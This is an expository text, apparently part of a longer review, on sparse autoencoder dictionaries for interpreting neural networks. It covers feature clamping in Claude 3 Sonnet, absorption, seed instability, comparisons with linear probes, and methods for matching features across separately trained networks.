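In 2023 it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people actually used. Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so working with it takes less compute. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

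In each dictionary, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, leaving it with roughly 12 million working latents.

A program can't easily check a label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", so the researchers asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted each of four labels, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For all four labels, passages that activated the latent strongly fitted well, while those that activated it weakly fitted less closely. The bridge latent, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. It also responded to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, though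 the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. The multilingual test matters because the ratings cover only passages that activate the latent, so they can't show whether it fails to respond to other passages about the bridge.

The researchers again found random latents much easier to interpret than random neurons. In the smallest dictionary, 82% of the latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. The interpretability comparison relied on 2024 labelling tools, and Cammarata has since found that newer tools make many more neurons look understandable. The low correlations don't depend on labels, so the latents do at least describe the model differently from its neurons.

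The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance that a concept had its own latent depended on how often its name occurred in the training text. This chance reached 50% when the name's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working latents to have a 50% chance of its own latent. The researchers thought that finding every feature in every layer this way would take much more computation than training Claude had.

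A reconstruction can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State could together identify New York City, although someone searching the latents' labels for "New York City" would find nothing.

Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, and outsiders can't record its activations to check these results. They can record activations from Google's open Gemma 3 models, for which Gemma Scope 2 provides a large public collection of dictionaries.

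### What happens when researchers clamp a latent

To clamp a latent is to hold its activation at a chosen value v while the model runs. This changes the layer's activation to

x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

and leaves everything else in x alone, including whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

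The experiments on computer code are more informative because code has right and wrong answers. One latent was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and other mistakes. When the researchers gave Claude correct code and clamped this latent at three times its maximum, Claude produced an error message. When they gave it faulty code and clamped the latent at a large negative value, Claude gave the result the code would have produced without the mistake. Another latent was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds. The researchers clamped it at five times its maximum and asked Claude about a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and said that the function returns a sum.

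Such values are far outside the normal range. If the latent in the worked example never exceeded 3, clamping it at ten times that would move the activation from (2, 1) to about (27, 13.5). The experiments show that the direction can cause the behaviour, but not that it does so at ordinary strength.

Setting an active latent to zero is a gentler way to test its effect. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two latents that did the most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" represented wanting to be alone and sadness. Some latents with higher average activations, such as one for the word "alone", had less effect on the answer, so the most active latents aren't always the most important.

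Later work found that the effect can also be gradual. Anthropic's researchers (October 2025) asked a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to draw a simple face in SVG, a code for describing pictures. Pushing down a latent that normally precedes the word "smile" turned the smile into a frown, and pushing it down less produced a straight mouth. They also found latents that make a word more likely steer the model better than latents that respond to the word. A label based only on the passages that activate a latent is therefore a poor guide to what clamping it will do.

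### Missing curve detectors

In 2017, researchers lacked candidates for meaningful directions in InceptionV1. Sparse autoencoders supply these candidates, and feature visualisation can then generate an image for each one. Gorton did this for five early layers, and also looked at photographs from ten ranges of activation. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce small activations, so she sampled positions with large activations more often.

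InceptionV1 is a useful test because researchers had already studied its curve detectors and knew where the gaps between their preferred angles were. Gorton tested her latents on the kind of drawn curves used to study those neurons. Some latents matched known neurons, and others responded to angles that no neuron covered. The loss doesn't reward finding curves or filling in missing angles, so the new detectors are better evidence for the method than latents that merely look sensible. They don't show that the network has a separate feature for each angle, though. If curves form a continuous shape in activation space, as Fel and colleagues found in 2026, a larger dictionary would simply divide the same range of angles more finely.

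Gorton also found latents that separate the meanings of single neurons. One neuron detects boundaries and responds more strongly when one side has fur. The dictionary has one latent for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. Another neuron, 3b:359, responds to curves at two very different angles. It contributes mainly to three latents, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the latent for both curves was a mistake by the autoencoder. When she raised the L1 penalty, that latent's highest activation fell and those of the two single-curve latents rose.

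This fits her suspicion, but the penalty might have produced the same result even if she were wrong. The penalty is lower for describing a curve with one latent than with a shared latent and a correction, just as it was lower for one latent than for two with the activation (2, 1).

To save computation, Gorton trained on only one branch of each of the last two layers. InceptionV1 splits these layers into parallel branches with convolutions of different sizes, and she expected each feature to stay within one branch. When she later trained on all the branches of layer 3b together, even the latents most concentrated in the 5-by-5 branch had only about 80% of their positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so her choice of branch suited them. But a dictionary trained on one branch will miss features that are spread over several. *Uncovering Branch specialization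 in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studied this question using the TopK variant and also found examples of features spread across layers.

### Better starting points and whole-turn dictionaries

Work on vision has also influenced how researchers train dictionaries for language models. Anthropic's October 2025 note cites a finding by Fel and colleagues that vision dictionaries can improve if every direction has to be a weighted average of real activations. The note applies a looser version of this idea to the start of training. The researchers base each latent's initial direction on a real activation instead of choosing it at random. They pick one activation per latent, subtract the average of all those they picked, and mix in some random noise. The result is used as both the latent's initial encoder vector and its initial direction.

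Activations don't fill their space evenly, so latents that start among them probably need to move less during training. On a dictionary of 524,000 latents for a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, the method reduced the number of active latents by about 17% and the squared error by about 4%. This is a real gain because changing the penalty improves one at the expense of the other. The note doesn't report whether the latents became easier to interpret.

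The amount of output is a bigger problem for anyone studying a conversation. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 50,000 activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. In June 2026, Anthropic described turn-averaged SAEs, which average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn and rebuild only that average, so the same answer produces 100 activations.

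The researchers trained both kinds of dictionary on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one test, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest latents in the per-token dictionary were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the turn-averaged dictionary was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

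Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two dictionaries. Given a turn's latents, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the turn-averaged dictionary and 95% of the time with the per-token one, whose latents often identified exact phrases. But when asked which latents described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. This is one language model's judgement, and a description can sound complete while leaving something out. Averaging makes brief events especially easy to miss, because one token of a 500-token answer contributes only 0.2% of the average.

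## Checking whether learned features belong to the network

A dictionary can rebuild a layer's activations perfectly and still divide them into the wrong parts. Suppose a network has a direction for each of three colours and three shapes, and every input is one coloured shape. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can rebuild any activation from two of them. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", is just as accurate and uses only one latent per input. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, although the network has six features.

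*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain what researchers had hoped to get from SAEs. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). Researchers have since tested dictionaries for each of these properties, and have tested whether a latent is active on every input its label describes.

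### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One dictionary had a latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone who wants all the tokens that start with either can use both latents.

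Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one property never occurs without another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose the network represents starting with S by a direction p and being the word "short" by a direction c, where p and c have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation x is then p for other words that start with S, and p + c for "short".

A dictionary with one latent for each direction has an L1 penalty of 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Now keep the direction p for latent 1, but give latent 2 the direction (p + c)/√2, with these encoders:

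f₁ = max(0, (p − c)·x)

f₂ = max(0, √2 c·x)

The latents' activations are 1 and 0 when x = p, and 0 and 1.41 when x = p + c. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty for p + c has fallen from 2 to 1.41. If p occurs in 25% of inputs and c in 5%, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.27. As a result, latent 1, which people would label "starts with S", does not activate on "short".

The absorbing solution works only because c never occurs without p. If it did, latent 2 would reconstruct it as p + c, wrongly adding p. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training a small SAE on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, at the frequencies above, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

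They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. They compared latents with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn a direction from labelled examples. One latent detected tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's positives that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. But this latent did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does when active.

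To check that the model used this contribution, the researchers removed latents one at a time and measured how strongly the model's output still favoured the correct first letter. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. Removing only the part of that latent outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. The model's ability to identify S as the first letter of "short" therefore depended on a latent whose label doesn't mention spelling.

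Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably undercounts absorption because it only includes cases where the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

Reading a latent's top-activating passages can't reveal this problem, because they show only where the latent is active. The Arabic latent in Anthropic's 2023 dictionary may have been an early case, because it did not activate on the prefix "al-" while another Arabic latent did. The gap would matter more for a latent labelled "deception", if someone took its inactivity as evidence that a model was being honest.

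### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out what a larger dictionary adds. They add a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and now counts it twice. In that case, the researchers replace the similar latents in the smaller dictionary with the new ones.

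They did this with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B. The larger dictionaries contained both kinds of latent, so the smaller ones were incomplete, but the larger ones used much of their extra space to describe the same information with fewer active latents.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble latents for "blue" and "square". The researchers tested whether such latents were atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's directions. The meta-SAE decomposed a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts often resembled latents in smaller dictionaries.

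This is good evidence that the dictionary's Einstein latent can be broken into smaller parts. It is weaker evidence that the network builds its representation of Einstein from those parts, because the meta-SAE is also trained to produce sparse descriptions and could make the same kinds of mistake. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the true units, and are unsure whether any exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

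### Changing only the seed

Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers matched them using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximise total similarity. They matched the encoder vectors and decoder directions separately. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

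Only 42% of 32,768 latents were shared in Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% of 131,000 were shared in Llama 3 8B. The cosine threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the test isn't especially strict.

Training with more seeds recovered some of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Latents that reappeared had better labels on average, but some latents with good labels did not reappear.

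Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, as did TopK dictionaries with a higher k. Longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, which helps explain why earlier studies reported that over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Similar latents in two of those dictionaries may therefore reflect the shared seed as well as a shared feature.

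### What stays the same when latents change

If a latent in one dictionary is missing from a second, the second may have failed to find the feature, or it may describe the same part of activation space differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 TopK dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a matching latent, meaning one whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it had a match in at most 5%.

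About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average latent reappeared in roughly three quarters of the runs. These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder vectors to match.

Stable latents also mattered more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing a set of them did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the unstable set had more total activity (stable latents were active only about 2.4 times as often). The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of unstable labels and 32% of stable ones. A dictionary from a single run therefore seems more trustworthy about broad patterns than about fragments of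 words.

A latent can be unstable without being noise. If many features lie in one plane, a dictionary can describe that plane with different sets of directions, and the random seed determines which set it learns. The researchers built an artificial case with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run.

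The same may be happening in GPT-2. Individual unstable latents rarely returned, but the subspace they covered in one run also captured the unstable latents of other runs well. This subspace is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure of effective dimension, it occupies 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents, so the unstable latents aren't confined to a few small, separate regions. The researchers say the artificial case demonstrates one possible mechanism but doesn't prove that this mechanism produces every unstable latent.

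Instability varies with the type of dictionary. All the dictionaries in this table have 16,384 latents and describe the same layer of GPT-2.

| Type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

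The dictionaries in the first two rows explain nearly the same variance, but the more stable one needs almost three times as many active latents. JumpReLU is a reasonable compromise, since it reconstructs nearly as well as TopK and has about a third as many unstable latents.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of dictionaries to test one takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stability within a single run. They measured neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded latents were more stable, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable because a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose directions.

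The researchers measured predictions by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70m, crowding alone scored 0.816 and frequency of activation scored 0.610. A classifier that combined these with four other statistics reached 0.869, and its score dropped little on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than guessing until they rescaled the statistics to fit the new model, which raised its score to 0.772.

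Crowding could be a misleading predictor if crowded latents were just more likely to have some direction within 45 degrees of them in the other dictionary. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the next best, so the matches were real. They treat this as evidence that reproducible subspaces don't explain their result. It isn't evidence against Gerasimov and colleagues' main claim, which concerns latents that have no match.

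In this study, the share of stable latents fell as the number of active latents (k) rose, from about 64% with k = 64 to 56% with k = 128 and 3% with k = 256. Most latents in the k = 256 dictionary were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable. That dictionary's descriptions are not very sparse, because the layer has 512 dimensions and k = 256 allows half that many latents to be active.

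In this study, as in the other two seed studies, all the runs processed the data in the same order. This probably makes dictionaries easier to match, so the figures for fully independent runs could be lower.

### Why more data isn't enough

Seeds might matter less if researchers trained on more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of Gemma-2-2B dictionary, the share of latents with a close match in the reference, by Paulo and Belrose's test, rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 25 million activations. A researcher who stopped training once reconstruction looked good would therefore have a dictionary in which most latents would still change with more data.

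More data helps dictionaries agree but can't guarantee it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents under certain conditions. These include that training comes close to the lowest possible loss and that every dictionary with that loss contains the same latents. More data makes the measured loss more accurate, but even an accurate loss can't distinguish between equally good dictionaries, as with features that fill a plane.

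The experiments on GPT-2 suggest that this limit matters in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share first fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no features, so a dictionary trained on one should score poorly on a good test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and used a language model to label the latents. In many settings, the average interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models.

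Even a transformer with random weights turns different tokens into different vectors, so an SAE can learn a latent that responds to one word, and that latent is easy to label. The label describes the text correctly, but the latent doesn't reflect anything the network learned. In Anthropic's 2023 test with shuffled weights, only the more complex latents depended on training. Averaging scores across latents hides this difference because a latent for one word counts as much as a latent for an abstract idea.

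Stability across seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones much better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, though the latents' labels could still score highly. Latents that reappear across seeds in a trained model are therefore more likely to reflect something the model learned. Showing that the model uses a latent still requires an experiment, such as removing it.

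### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

If a latent corresponds to a concept, it should detect that concept well. Chanin and colleagues compared the best latent for each letter of the alphabet with a linear probe for that letter, and no dictionary matched the probes. Latents in sparser dictionaries tended to be usually right when active but missed many cases, while those in less sparse dictionaries caught more cases but made more false detections. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples of the task, but a researcher who has such examples has little reason to use the worse detector.

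In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes performed almost perfectly, even on types of prompt missing from their training data. Classifiers built from a few SAE latents did worse. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

Kenny Peng and four co-authors replied to results like these in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They accept that SAEs may be poor tools for detecting or changing a concept researchers have already chosen, but argue that SAEs are good at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. A probe can't do this because someone has to label its examples first. For example, nobody would have trained a probe for high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 before anyone had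 noticed them.

This reply is convincing about what SAEs are for, but it doesn't remove the other problems. A latent that appears in only one run can still suggest a useful hypothesis, which a researcher can test by collecting labelled examples and training a probe. A missing latent is much harder to interpret. If a dictionary has no latent for deception, the SAE might have missed the concept, split it or absorbed it into more specific latents. SAEs can therefore show that a model represents a concept, but failing to find a latent doesn't show that the model lacks it.

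### Making dictionaries more consistent

Several groups have tried to reduce the influence of the seed. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and others introduced in 2025, require every direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations, so the directions from two runs on the same data must lie in the same limited region. Other researchers train two dictionaries together and penalise differences between them, or put the latents in a fixed order, much as Matryoshka autoencoders do. Song and colleagues have argued that consistency should be a priority for the field.

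Gerasimov and colleagues took a simpler approach. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and remained competitive on standard benchmarks. But the further training made some latents less stable, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. The method also requires several training runs to produce one dictionary.

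Agreement between dictionaries is useful evidence only if they could have differed. If training rewards two dictionaries for matching, both may learn the same artefact. Requiring directions to lie near an average of activations carries a similar risk, because it could exclude a real feature that lies elsewhere. Researchers who use these methods therefore need other evidence that the latents are real, such as their effect on the model's output.

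### A theory of atomic features

Others think that unstable dictionaries are mostly too small or too sparse. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a network's activation on any input is an exact sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a fixed list of M. They prove that if the inputs include enough different combinations of atoms, the list is unique in the sense that any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least K of its entries on some inputs. Such a dictionary must sometimes use more than K entries if it has exactly M, and at least 2K if it has fewer.

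A real SAE usually has room for only m latents, with m much smaller than M. The main theorem concerns which atoms such a dictionary finds. If pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain atom i, the dictionary recovers the atom when

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms rarer than the m most common. A small dictionary should therefore contain the most common atoms, and larger ones should keep them and add rarer ones.

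The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. Some of these collections overlapped, but principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, gave matches for at most 15% of directions on the same collections.

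The theory also predicts that general latents lost through splitting will return in larger dictionaries. Suppose all pets are dogs or cats. A dictionary with room for one latent about pets learns "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat".

Something like this happened with a latent for the prefix "a". In the dictionary of 512 latents, it detected 96% of the examples with the prefix "ab". The corresponding latent in a dictionary of 2,048 detected only 24%, because a separate latent detected most of them instead. In the largest dictionary, the figure rose back to 95%.

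This seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in larger dictionaries. The likely explanation is that Peng and colleagues raised k, the number of active latents, from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. When they used the higher value for the small dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. A dictionary with enough active latents to use both "starts with S" and "short" gains nothing by merging them. For this reason, they suggest that Anthropic's large dictionaries are too sparse.

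However, all three seed studies found that raising k makes TopK dictionaries less stable. According to the theory, k should match the number of atoms active on an input, but nobody knows that number for a real model.

The theorem also guarantees much less than the experiments found. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size, far more slowly than a constant share such as 70% would. Peng and colleagues' simulations also recover many more atoms than the theorem guarantees, so the guarantee may be too low. But the high overlap could also come from something other than atoms, such as common topics that any sparse description of the texts would pick out. The researchers suggest testing the theory next on residual streams, where the studies of GPT-2 and Pythia-70m found that many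 latents depend on the seed.

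## How features are matched between separately trained networks

Researchers have to compare separately trained networks to test universality, the third claim of *Zoom In*, because a second dictionary for the same network can only test the dictionary.

Universality can mean that two networks contain the same features, such as a detector for a particular curve, or that they also build those features with the same circuits. It can instead mean that they share only an overall geometry, so that inputs with similar activations in one network have similar activations in the other. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, add that two networks could follow the same algorithm using different parts, or give the same answers by different algorithms.

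Separately trained networks may differ in seed, training data, size or architecture, and a feature that reappears after one of these changes may not reappear after another. Gurnee and colleagues changed only the seed, assuming this was the smallest change, to get a rough upper limit on the agreement to expect after larger changes.

### Why weights can't be compared directly

Suppose unit 1 in a layer detects curves and unit 2 detects fur. Swapping the two units, together with all the weights into and out of them, doesn't change the network's output for any image. But unit 1 now detects fur, so comparing its weights before and after the swap would make the two networks look very different. A layer with 96 units can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁰ ways, and the random start of training determines which order a network ends up with.

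Features in a transformer's residual stream are even harder to match, because rotating the stream's coordinates can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If two models use different coordinates, putting those coordinates in a different order won't help. If one layer is wider than the other, their weight vectors also have different numbers of entries.

### Matching by correlation

Researchers therefore compare what the units do. The usual procedure has four steps:

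1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record every unit's activation.
2. Correlate each unit i in the first network with each unit j in the second.
3. Pair the units that correlate best.
4. Compare these correlations with the level expected by chance.

If aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of the two units, with averages μᵢ and μⱼ and standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ, their correlation is

ρᵢⱼ = average[(aᵢ − μᵢ)(bⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

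The correlation between two units' activations is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, even if one unit's activations are ten times as large as the other's. In a language model, each token counts as one input.

There are several ways to choose the pairs. Suppose the first network has units A and B, the second has P and Q, and the correlations are:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
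| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Suppose units A and B in one network both match unit P in another network better than they match unit Q, and P's best match is A. If A and B each take their best match, both pair with P. If every unit needs its own partner, the highest total similarity comes from pairing A with P and B with Q, although B and Q have little in common. If two units must be each other's best match, only A and P are paired. One-to-one pairing can therefore understate the agreement between networks when one uses two units for something the other does with one.

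Every unit has a best match, even in an unrelated network. With 100 inputs, the correlation between two unrelated units varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If a unit is compared with 10,000 unrelated units, the largest correlation is typically about 3.8 standard deviations above zero, or nearly 0.4. With 100 million inputs, it would be about 0.0004.

The calculation is too optimistic for latents that are rarely active. If 10,000 latents are each active on one of 100 inputs, about 100 will be active on the same input and correlate perfectly. *SharedSAE* (2026), which compares a jointly trained dictionary with separately trained ones, matches latents from the separate dictionaries only if each is active at least ten times.

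Units may also correlate because something affects the whole layer, such as a token's position in the text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured the chance level on the models themselves. They replaced the neurons of each layer in the second model with random mixtures of those neurons, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is

excessᵢ = average over models of (best ρ with a neuron − best ρ with a random mixture)

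The mixtures contain much the same information as the neurons, so a high excess correlation is evidence that the networks share individual neurons, not just similar layers.

### Comparing whole layers

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two layers without pairing their units. Let X and Y be tables of the two layers' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. Then

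CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result lies between 0 and 1. One can get the same number by recording how similar every two inputs are in each layer and comparing the two sets of similarities. Reordering or rotating a layer's units doesn't change these similarities, so it doesn't change CKA.

This also means CKA can't show whether two networks share individual features. Suppose one layer has a unit for x₁ and a unit for x₂, which are independent and have equal variance. Another layer has the units 0.7x₁ + 0.7x₂ and 0.7x₁ − 0.7x₂. The CKA between the two layers is 1, but no unit in one layer has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other.

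CKA also gives little weight to features with small activations. If two layers share one feature with a variance of 10, and each also has an unshared feature with a variance of 1, their CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though they share only half their features.

CKA can be high even for unrelated layers. For two layers of d units with random, unrelated activations on n inputs, CKA is roughly d/(d + n), which is 0.5 for 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs. This matters for the claim that models represent inputs more similarly as they get better. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) cites work by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, who found that this trend disappeared for CKA after they controlled for the models' width and depth.

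### Matches between image networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image networks with nearly the same architecture as AlexNet, an early and influential design, from different random starts. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of ImageNet test images correctly. The researchers wanted to know whether the networks had also learned the same features. Some units had almost perfect counterparts in another network, but many did not:

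| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

The other network might lack the feature, or it might spread the feature over several units. To find out which, Li and colleagues predicted each unit's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with an L1 penalty to keep the number of units small. An average of 4.7 units gave good predictions in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks learn the same small subspaces but represent them with different directions, and Gerasimov and colleagues found much the same for unstable latents eleven years later. Li and colleagues' conclusion is well supported only for early layers, because predictions in the three deeper layers were poor, for reasons they did not fully understand.

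Correlation alone can't show that two units detect the same thing. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies could correlate strongly because dogs have fur. They thought a proper test would first establish what a unit detects, then show that the same feature forms in many networks, and finally that similar weights connect it to its neighbours.

In 2020, researchers had only begun to look for the same well-understood features in different networks. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which have quite different architectures. They also saw a couple of low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places (the Places365 dataset) instead of ImageNet. Each example is more convincing than a correlation, because the researchers had studied both kinds of detector closely in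 InceptionV1. But both kinds form in early layers, where Li and colleagues had also found the most agreement.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces images, with vision models that process them. The researchers generated 1,600 images with the GAN and compared where in each image the units were active. They kept a pair of units if each was among the other's five closest matches. A Rosetta neuron is a unit in the GAN with such a partner in every other model.

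Mutual matches are weak evidence by themselves, because the two most similar units in any pair of networks are always each other's best match. Requiring a match in every model makes accidental matches less likely. The researchers also used the matches to find images from the GAN that resembled a given sketch or cartoon, which suggests that the matched units represent similar things. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends the search to language models from different developers, such as Pythia-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and OPT-13B.

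### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues ran the same 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they said there was no principled threshold. In one model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggested that universal neurons might become rarer in larger models. Size wouldn't explain the difference between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, though, because they are about the same size.

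A neuron that had a close match in one model usually had one in all of them. On average, a neuron's best correlation was only 0.05 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. Universality therefore seems to depend more on the neuron than on the choice of models.

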